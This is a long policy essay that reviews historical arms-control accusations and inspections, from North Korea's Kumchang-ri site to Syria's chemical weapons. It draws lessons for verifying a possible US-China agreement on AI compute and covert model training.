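The United States got inside a suspicious site in North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and related facilities at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, it was promised fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. With inspectors watching Yongbyon, American intelligence agencies began looking for hidden nuclear work elsewhere.

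In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a second plutonium site. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. Not all the other agencies agreed. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, suspects in the retrospective *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the DIA's prior beliefs shaped its finding. The DIA's director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever agreement it signed.

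An American delegation went to Pyongyang in November 1998 to demand access to the tunnels, which North Korea said were for storing food. North Korea asked for $300 million in return for access, but in March 1999 it dropped the demand for cash and accepted a visit. It received help with growing potatoes, and the day before the team left, Washington announced 400,000 tons of food aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. Officials insisted that the food was purely humanitarian, but Froscher describes it as given in exchange for access. The donation brought the year's total to 600,000 tons, which NTI values at about $300 million.

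Six months after the first demand, 14 Americans entered the site. They spent about three days measuring and filming the tunnels, and chose their own route. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and nobody had ever installed equipment in them, according to the State Department's report in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The site did not violate the agreement "at present". According to the full findings in FAS's *Kumchangni*, the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but could hold one after substantial modifications.

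Some skeptics argued that North Korea had moved equipment out before the visit, since satellites had shown more vehicles and people than usual. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage at which such equipment would arrive. The State Department (2000) reported that a second team found the tunnels unchanged and still empty a year later. By then the Americans had as good an answer about one site as any accuser could expect, but getting it had taken six months and a great deal of food. Giving aid in exchange for access also teaches a government that is short of money that it can benefit from having a suspicious site.

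The false alarm nearly ended the wider agreement. Together with a North Korean missile launch over Japan, it led Congress to threaten to stop funding the fuel oil. The Clinton administration kept the funding by promising to review its policy, and the inspection helped the administration meet Congress's conditions.

The agreement collapsed three years later over a different suspicion. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and a North Korean official admitted it in ambiguous terms. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea restarted Yongbyon. By the end of June 2003 it had recovered enough plutonium for four or five weapons, and it tested its first weapon in 2006. The CIA had estimated that the enrichment plant might produce material for two or more weapons a year by about the middle of the decade. Ending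 the agreement over that future danger left North Korea free to recover plutonium for weapons almost at once.

Froscher cautions that late deliveries, hostile legislators and North Korean threats had already weakened the agreement. But the sequence of events shows that the worry about data centers becoming "dry tinder" after an agreement lapses applies even when the accuser is right.

### A radar in the wrong place

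The accusation that proved correct concerned a large radar, which nobody could hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior might guide interceptors toward incoming warheads and help defend the whole country, and the treaty was meant to prevent such a nationwide defense.

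In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). The radar was some 30 stories high, stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Satellites could show where it was and which way it faced, so the Americans did not have to infer a violation from a faint signal.

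Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in a private note from December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also wrote that the Americans disputed Moscow's numerous explanations.

The United States pressed the Soviet Union for years to dismantle the radar. In August 1988 it said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down, and it considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, but it dropped that condition in September 1989. A month later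 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began taking it down in the spring of 1990.

The dispute ended because Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons more than he wanted the radar. Technical proof had been available since 1983, but his predecessors had still admitted nothing. American leaders could wait because one unfinished radar would not change the balance of power in a few months.

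American hardliners were right that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, but they were probably wrong to take it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms-control experts who wrote that it was an early-warning radar. The defense minister and the general staff chose Krasnoyarsk mainly because it was cheaper than a legal site farther north, which would have had a brutal climate and no infrastructure. A Chinese company or ministry might likewise leave a data center undeclared just to avoid the cost of monitoring equipment.

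## Disputed chemical-weapons accusations, from Yellow Rain to Syria

While the argument over Soviet nuclear tests was about their size, arguments over chemical weapons are more often about purpose, which is also the main uncertainty about the building in the inland province. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas, and thionyl chloride is used to make both pesticides and nerve gas. A factory can legally produce either chemical, just as a data center can legally run an online shop.

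The United States was the main accuser in five such disputes after 1981. It was largely right about Syria and wrong, or very probably wrong, in the other four. Two of the mistaken accusations ended in American attacks.

### Yellow droplets and bee droppings

On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in Berlin that the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi (Tucker, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, 2001). Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong who had fought on the American side, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain. They said that people under it vomited, bled and sometimes died. An American university laboratory then found trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia and in a few later samples.

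The US government already suspected the Soviet Union of keeping illegal germ weapons. In 1979, anthrax had killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials had blamed tainted meat.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues examined the yellow spots and found that they were mostly pollen from local plants. The pollen had lost its protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. The giant honeybees of Southeast Asia leave their nests in swarms and defecate together, often too high for anyone below to see them. In 1984 a shower of their feces fell on Meselson and two other scientists in a Thai forest.

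American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to the weapon to carry the toxin into people's lungs. This theory did not explain why bees had already digested the pollen.

Bee droppings did not explain the trichothecene toxins reported in early samples, but American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and found none. The early positive results may have come from moldy food, which can contain these toxins naturally, or from laboratory errors. The evidence now fits explanations that involve no chemical or biological weapons except riot-control agents, although a few specialists still defend parts of the accusation. United Nations investigators could not settle the matter because they never got into Laos or Cambodia.

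The United States stood by its accusation but did not respond with force. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, described how in 1984 the Reagan administration put the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet violations, and was still repeating it three years later. Officials also used the charge to argue for making new American chemical weapons, and production began in 1987.

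The Soviet Union was in fact running a huge secret germ-weapons program, which became public after the Cold War. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk had escaped from the military laboratory. Meselson, who had thought the tainted-meat story plausible, led the investigation that disproved it. Similarly, an American official could be right that China was training models in secret but wrong about the building in the inland province. Finding a chemical plant there would clear the building, but it would be little evidence of whether China was training models elsewhere.

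### The Yinhe and its 600 containers

The 1993 accusation involved the United States and China, the two governments that would matter most in a compute agreement. In late July, American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In an oral history excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), an American diplomat recalled that officials considered this "solid gold intelligence". National Security Adviser Anthony Lake had already lost patience with China and insisted on acting.

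The ship was allegedly carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. China angrily denied the charge, and American warships and aircraft followed the ship around the Persian Gulf while diplomats spent days looking for a country that would let it dock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Under a compromise, the ship would go to the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials would direct the search, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993).

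Inspectors searched all 600 containers. Before they had finished, Beijing announced that the cargo bound for Iran had proved it right, while the State Department wanted several more days to complete the search, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). On September 4, about six weeks after the first report, the State Department admitted that the search had found no sign of the chemicals.

China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that the State Department called the episode "unfortunate". The department neither apologized nor paid.

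The inspection worked well as a way to clear an innocent party. A third country acceptable to both sides ran it, and the result was so clear that the accuser conceded within a day or so. However, a ship is much easier to search than a country, because inspectors can finish the job by opening every container. An accuser who finds a chemical plant in one Chinese province can still wonder about the next province.

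In China the Yinhe became a standard example of American bullying. According to a popular but unconfirmed Chinese story, the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal, which helped persuade Beijing to build its own navigation system. Chinese officials who remember the case would have reason to distrust American claims that secret intelligence about a data center was solid. But the experience did not turn Beijing against all inspections, and in 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections.

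### A soil sample from Khartoum

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had lived in Sudan until 1996, and American officials believed he had a financial connection to the factory.

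The physical evidence was a soil sample secretly taken near the plant. According to CBS News' *Sudan Plant*, American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical whose only known use was to make nerve gas. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported that the sample was supposedly two months old at the time of the attack and had sat for a month before analysis. The government released little other information about it.

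A single positive sample is weak evidence if an agency has been testing many places. Suppose a laboratory wrongly finds EMPTA in 1% of clean samples, and the agency takes one sample from each of 50 factories that have no EMPTA (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the agency also required a second, independent sample from the same factory to test positive, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

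Doubts emerged within days. The international agency that oversees the chemical weapons treaty disputed the claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the socialist news site WSWS (1998). The German ambassador in Khartoum, Werner Daum, told his government on the day of the strike that the factory mainly made medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs, according to *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

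The factory's owner later hired Thomas Tullius, who chaired the chemistry department at Boston University, to oversee new tests. Tullius collected samples from 13 places, including an intact septic tank into which chemicals from the whole plant had drained. WSWS (1999) reported that none contained EMPTA or its breakdown product, EMPA. The owner had an interest in the result, and nobody can prove that the first sample was bad. But a plant that made EMPTA in any quantity would probably have left some trace in the tank.

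Sudan asked the United Nations to check the American claim, according to news reports collected by the Acronym Institute (1998). Former president Jimmy Carter called for an independent investigation, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Doubts Cast in US Over Alleged Sudan CW-Precursor Factory* (1998). The Clinton administration resisted both requests. It had not asked to see the factory before the attack, and no American official had publicly named Sudan as a confirmed maker of chemical weapons, according to ZNetwork's *The 25th anniversary of a shameful act of US state terrorism*. The missiles killed one employee, wounded eleven other people and destroyed the largest medicine factory in Khartoum.

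The strike did not lead to a war, since Sudan had no way to hit back, but it may have made later warnings less effective. The 9/11 Commission thought that the questionable evidence about Al-Shifa was one of several things that probably made officials more reluctant to strike at bin Laden again.

### Iraq's missing weapons

The dispute over Iraq began with real chemical weapons, which Iraq had used against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Scientists found traces of sarin and mustard gas in bomb craters near a Kurdish village four years after an attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993). After driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the victors imposed a ceasefire that required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its long-range missiles. United Nations inspectors would verify the declarations and supervise the destruction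 of the weapons. The Security Council would lift the sanctions on Iraq's trade only after this was done.

Iraq cheated at first. It hid nuclear program equipment and denied until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. But in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it was hiding. Because no inspectors were present and Iraq kept poor records, it lost the best proof that the weapons were gone.

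The inspectors then took what Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had used in war and what they had seen destroyed, and called the remainder unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who led the later chemical and biological inspections, gave the Security Council an example in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number dropped at 13,000. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

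Those 6,500 bombs were the difference between two Iraqi figures about a long and chaotic war. Nobody had seen the bombs, and either figure could have been wrong. A country that filled 100,000 bombs and shells and kept good records for 97% of them would be unable to account for 3,000, even if it hid nothing.

Blix was careful not to assume that the unaccounted-for items still existed. In his briefing of March 7, reproduced by Al-Bab, he said that they called above all for credible accounts, or for the items themselves "if they exist". President George W. Bush had been less careful on January 28, the day after Blix gave the example of the bombs, when he told Congress that Iraq had once had enough material to make more than 25,000 liters of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying it. The figure was an upper limit on what Iraq could have produced, but to most listeners it must have sounded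 like an estimate of what it still had. A rival could make the same mistake about chips missing from a country's accounts.

### Why Iraq did not close the gaps

Some of the gaps were probably impossible to close. Inspectors could dig up fragments of bombs that Iraq had blown up in 1991, but they could not measure how much anthrax or nerve agent someone had poured into the ground twelve years earlier. Iraqi officials had also burned documents to hide the programs, and now needed them to show that the programs had ended.

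Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, also had reasons not to be fully open. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He also feared for his own safety, with some reason. American intelligence had used the 1990s inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and a four-day American and British bombing campaign in December 1998 hit some of the same services.

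Iraq could not count on being rewarded for honesty, either. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that the sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons, and a year later an American law made Saddam's removal official policy. As Coe and Vaynman's model suggests, the threat of punishment gives a state little reason to comply if it expects the same treatment whether or not it cheats.

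By late 2002, even Iraq's efforts to comply looked suspicious. American intelligence intercepted an order to remove references to nerve agents from military instructions, and Secretary of State Colin Powell played it to the Security Council as evidence of concealment. Researchers who studied captured Iraqi records for the American military later concluded that the regime had been trying to make sure nothing left over from the old programs would put it in breach. This is close to Jervis's spiral, except that the United States was suspicious because Iraq had lied for a decade.

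### What inspectors reported before the invasion

The inspectors left just before the bombing of December 1998. They returned on November 27, 2002, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). Blix led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear questions.

The nuclear case against Iraq was the weakest. IAEA (2003) recalled that the agency had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues by December 1998. According to the United Nations, ElBaradei told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. He also saw no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990.

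Blix could not be as definite about chemical and biological weapons. After Powell's presentation in February, Blix told the Council that Iraq should hand over any banned weapons for destruction or, if there were none, provide credible evidence of that. He added that inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine and present in public. The National Security Archive has published the speech.

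Blix's report of March 7 was more encouraging. Inspectors had searched for underground chemical and biological facilities with ground-penetrating radar and found none, according to the transcript by CNN (2003). Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. His teams had visited dozens of sites suggested by intelligence agencies without finding banned weapons, which should have made the agencies doubt their sources.

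Inspectors found one violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq agreed to let them destroy the missiles. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, Blix called this a "substantial measure of disarmament". Iraq was also digging up a site where it had destroyed weapons in 1991, to clear up some of the doubt about quantities.

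Blix's staff finished UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) two weeks before the invasion. More than 100 of its 173 pages deal with groups of questions that were still open. Blix told the Council that resolving the key ones would take months, not weeks or years.

The United States and its closest allies would not wait that long. Their draft resolution, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, gave Iraq until March 17 to convince the Council that it was cooperating fully and handing over all its banned weapons. A country without such weapons could hardly have passed that test in ten days. The Council never voted on the draft. On March 19 Blix presented a work program with twelve key tasks, according to ReliefWeb, and the invasion began within hours.

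Prior belief helps explain why the inspections changed so few minds in Washington. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding some by March if they existed. Finding none should have reduced the official's confidence to 82%. If the official thought Iraq was so good at hiding weapons that the inspectors had only a 5% chance, finding none should have reduced it to just under 90%. A few more months of inspections would not have changed this second official's confidence much either.

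### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. They could go anywhere, read captured files and question scientists who no longer had to fear Saddam. David Kay, the group's first leader, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong".

In its main report, in September 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that there were no credible signs that it had resumed production. The nuclear program had also ended in 1991, and Iraq appeared to have given up biological weapons in the mid-1990s. The group thought Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of these programs after sanctions ended, but it found no written plan for doing so. Some of his generals had believed Iraq had chemical weapons until he told them otherwise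 shortly before the war.

Iraq did still have some chemical weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs since the invasion. They dated from before 1991, many were corroded, and Iraq's government had apparently lost track of them. Part of the gap in the accounts had therefore been real, but it came from forgotten leftovers rather than the active programs Bush and Powell had described.

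### Cause or justification

On a rival reading of the Iraq case, the Bush administration had decided to overthrow Saddam for other reasons and chose the weapons as the argument most likely to persuade everyone else, so the false alarm did not cause the war. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction for bureaucratic reasons, because it was the one issue everyone could agree on.

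The United States' treatment of North Korea also supports this reading. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. They had better evidence of a nuclear program there than in Iraq, but the United States did not attack.

But the belief that Iraq had kept some weapons was not simply invented. Intelligence agencies in France and Germany, which opposed the war, suspected it too. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis, the political scientist behind the spiral model, found that the analysts had been far too certain. He also found that the most plausible inference from what they knew was still that Iraq had active programs, so better analysis would have made them less confident but would not have led them to the truth.

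The break-even formula can accommodate both readings. Suppose that an attack brings the attacker some benefit B, such as the removal of a hated ruler, whether or not the accusation is true. If the formula leaves out retaliation, the break-even belief becomes

p* = (C − B) / (qL).

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack brings a loss of 10 units, the feared weapons threaten a loss of 50, and the attack is sure to eliminate them. With no side benefit, the president should attack only if the accusation is at least 20% likely to be true. A side benefit of 8 lowers the threshold to 4%, and with a benefit of 10 or more the president would attack without any evidence.

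Bush may not have needed the evidence, but he did need Congress, and his main ally, British Prime Minister Tony Blair, needed a vote in Parliament. Many of the legislators who voted for war would have found it hard to do so if Iraq's accounts had balanced. The alarm was therefore probably necessary for the war in the form it took, but far from sufficient. Under a compute agreement, an unexplained building could similarly help a leader who already wanted a confrontation with China win support for it. However, few American politicians have wanted to overthrow China's government by force, and a false alarm would probably not change that.

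### The accusation that proved largely right

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened airstrikes. To avoid them, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Inspectors had to work in the middle of a civil war.

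The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and of the chemicals that ships carried out of the country in 2014. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They recorded 26 outstanding issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some of the unresolved issues involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. The director-general spoke of "11 years of obstruction" in *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025).

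Syria's government, like Iraq's, had a record of gas attacks, an incomplete declaration and a long list of excuses. But Iraq had used no chemical weapons for more than a decade when the United States invaded, while the attacks in Syria continued. Sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and someone used chlorine in Douma in 2018. The United States answered both with airstrikes, as Flatoff notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). International investigators later attributed both attacks to Assad's forces. Russia and two former OPCW inspectors disputed the finding on Douma, but the evidence about Khan Shaykhun was strong, and it showed that Syria still had sarin or could make it.

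The diplomatic response was slow. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did nothing, and the following April the member states suspended some of its rights under the convention.

Inspectors got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW had information about more than 100 suspicious locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Inspectors verified in August that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, and in early November they identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical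 weapons, according to Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

Far fewer chemical munitions have so far been found in Syria, where the accusation was right, than in Iraq, where it was wrong. Counting munitions would therefore have been a poor test of either government's honesty. The Syrian bombs matter because they link a hidden stockpile to attacks that Assad's government denied. An inspector who found 500 undeclared chips in a Chinese warehouse would likewise need to know whether anyone had been training a model on them.

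The new Syrian government wants the matter closed but still cannot fully account for Assad's chemical weapons. By June it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Yet its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible. Israel bombed known stocks after Assad fell, which Katoub said had made the search harder. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo. If a cooperative government cannot close such gaps, similar gaps in Iraq's accounting were weak evidence that Saddam was hiding weapons.

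The discovery did not convince everyone, either. At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and said the organization had long ago compromised itself. Russia had been Assad's main ally, and accepting the findings would have meant admitting that it had spent years defending a leader who lied.

### Which accusations ended in force

The table summarizes the five cases.

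| Case | Signal | Reason to believe it | Time | Access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Rain | Refugees' accounts and a few positive samples | Suspected Soviet germ weapons | Years, with no agreed end | None in Laos or Cambodia | Public accusations |
| Yinhe | Secret intelligence about a cargo | Earlier disputes with China | 6 weeks | The whole ship | Warships followed it, then a search |
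| Al-Shifa | One soil sample | Bin Laden's links to Sudan | 2 months from sample to strike | Not requested | Cruise missiles |
| Iraq | Gaps in accounts and secret intelligence | Past gas attacks and lies | 12 years | Wide from November 2002 | Sanctions, bombing, invasion |
| Syria | Gas attacks and gaps in accounts | Repeated gas attacks | 13 years so far | Limited until December 2024 | Airstrikes, loss of treaty rights |

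The strength of the evidence does not explain which targets the United States attacked. The United States bombed Al-Shifa on the basis of one soil sample but only followed the Yinhe, even though its officials considered their intelligence on the ship excellent.

Relative power explains it much better. The United States attacked Sudan, Iraq and Syria, which could do little to it in return, but not the Soviet Union or China, which had nuclear weapons. The nuclear disputes described earlier fit the same pattern. The United States accused the Soviet Union twice, Russia once and China once without using force, and it responded to North Korea, which could shell the South Korean capital, with a visit and food aid. None of these cases is an exception, but there are few of them, and the famous ones are not a random sample.

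The earlier formula for the break-even belief, p* = (C + rW) / (qL), shows why the target's power matters so much. Suppose a president fears a loss of 20 units from a hidden chemical weapons plant. Attacking a weak country might mean a loss of 1 unit, carry no risk of a wider war and be certain to work. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. Against China, with the earlier figures of a 10-unit loss from the attack, a 10% risk of a war that would mean a loss of 500, and an even chance of success, the threshold would be 60/10, or 600%, so no evidence could justify the attack. For the threshold to fall to 5%, the feared loss would have to be 2,400 units, or 120 times as large. Only someone who thinks covert training would be a catastrophe on that scale should expect Washington to treat a suspected Chinese data center as it treated Al-Shifa.

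Hostility was neither enough to cause an attack nor always necessary. Washington's relations with Moscow were terrible in 1981, but it went no further than speeches and reports. It attacked Sudan in 1998, when the two countries were on bad terms but Sudan was not a leading enemy.

Allowing inspections helped the accused only when the accuser was prepared to accept the result. The search of the Yinhe ended that dispute. In March 2003 inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, but the invasion began anyway. Sudan never had the chance to open its factory to inspectors. The accuser's wish to act therefore mattered, but it led to different actions. Lake insisted on doing something about the Yinhe, and because the ship was Chinese, that meant a negotiated search.

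Both attacks on mistaken grounds also followed a terrorist attack that the accused government had not carried out. The United States struck Al-Shifa 13 days after the embassy bombings and invaded Iraq 18 months after the attacks of September 11. In both cases American leaders had just seen the harm a missed threat could do, and became less willing to tolerate uncertainty about another one. The satellite image of the building in the inland province would therefore be more dangerous in the month after an AI-assisted attack on an American city, even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

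## Whether an accused state could clear itself before its rival acts

The search of the Yinhe cleared one ship, and the visit to Kumchang-ri cleared one set of tunnels. A state accused of covert training would find it harder to clear itself, because its rival would want to know whether the state had a secret site anywhere.

### One building and the whole country

Baker and colleagues treat checking known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. A state can account for the work of its known data centers by producing records and admitting inspectors. But it cannot produce evidence that no one has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips scattered across many small sites. Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative" and that monitoring can at most make it likely that serious cheating will be discovered in time.

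A single inspection can do little to reduce suspicion. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a covert site. If the site exists, they think there is a 70% chance that it is in one of 20 suspicious buildings, all equally likely, and a 30% chance that it is somewhere they have not thought of. Inspecting one building and finding a chemical plant lowers their estimate of the chance that China has a covert site from 20% to 19.4%. Inspecting all 20 and finding no covert site lowers it to 7%.

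The remaining 7% is not tied to any known location. The president would have no suspicious building left to bomb, but could still decide because of that 7% that the agreement was not worth keeping. Inspections therefore protect an accused state better against an attack than against sanctions or the end of the agreement.

International inspectors sometimes judge a whole country. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use if years of wide access have revealed no sign of anything undeclared. Japan accepted the necessary inspection rules in December 1999, but the agency did not reach this conclusion about it until 2004, even though Japan was cooperative and few governments were very suspicious of it. An accused state could not build such a record after the accusation.

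### A private commission in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with doubts about compliance with their first agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defenses. It met at least twice a year, in private. A government with a suspicion described it to the other side's delegates, who consulted their government and returned with an explanation, often at a later session. The accuser then compared the explanation with later satellite images. The commission had no inspectors or judge, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments were willing.

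Secretary of State Cyrus Vance described its early cases in a report to the Senate in 1978. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the freeze on launchers if they had held missiles. The Soviet delegates said they were underground launch-control posts. American intelligence kept watching, and in early 1977 Washington accepted the explanation. The Soviet Union complained in turn about shelters that hid American silos from its satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but eventually made the shelters half as large.

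The commission could also end a dispute without a verdict. After the United States objected that Soviet crews seemed to be testing an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles, the activity soon stopped, and the two governments never agreed whether it had been a violation.

The commission did clear an innocent party in the silo case, but doing so took about four years. The United States could wait because a few extra silos would not have changed the balance of power, and because a launch-control post gradually comes to look different from a missile silo. A data center looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. The commission failed in the one case where the accuser was plainly right, the radar at Krasnoyarsk. By 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was complaining that the commission had become a place where Soviet violations disappeared from view.

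### Inspectors at twelve hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much faster procedure on paper, with a deadline for each step. A member state that suspects another can first ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other state's territory, declared or not, which that state has no right to refuse.

| Step | Time allowed |
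|---|---|
| The OPCW's 41-member council may block the request | 12 hours after receiving it |
| The accused state learns which site inspectors will visit | At least 12 hours before they reach the country |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they reach the country |
| The host lets them inside | 108 hours after they reach the country |
| Inspectors do their work | Up to 84 hours |
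| The final report is ready | 30 days after the inspection ends |

If the team arrives after the minimum notice and everyone uses all the time allowed, the inspection ends eight and a half days after the accused state learns of the site. The final report comes about five and a half weeks after that first notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

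Inside the site, the host can use managed access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, limit what the inspectors test samples for, and let them enter only some of the rooms, which they choose. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

These rules would work well if the building in the inland province were a chemical plant, because inspectors could see at once that it held no servers. The delay before entry would matter little. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers weighing some 160 tonnes in total, so removing them would take trucks, and inspectors could watch the gates for those while they waited. But if the building were a secret military data center running permitted work, managed access could keep inspectors from confirming that the work was permitted.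 The convention lets a host log off its computers and cover its electronic equipment, which is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but inspectors looking for covert training would need to see what those computers had been doing.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, although the United States has accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violating it. An accuser has reason to hold back because a clean result would embarrass it, as the Yinhe search embarrassed Washington. The choice of site might also reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return. The first request will seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

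In October 2021, 45 states took the milder step of asking for an explanation, putting questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, meeting the deadline, but its letter consisted largely of questions of its own, and the accusers did not consider the matter settled.

Short-notice inspection can become routine. In 1986, 35 European and North American states agreed that any of them could inspect a suspicious military exercise within 36 hours of asking. American officers used this right the following summer to watch Soviet troops near Minsk, and many more inspections followed. But these inspections expose much less than a visit to a weapons laboratory or an AI company would, and they only have to establish what a large number of soldiers are doing in the open.

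### Hotlines and unanswered calls

A hotline is faster still, but it carries only words. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which a long message between the leaders could take half a day to transmit and decode. President Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. He told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that American aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack on Egypt.

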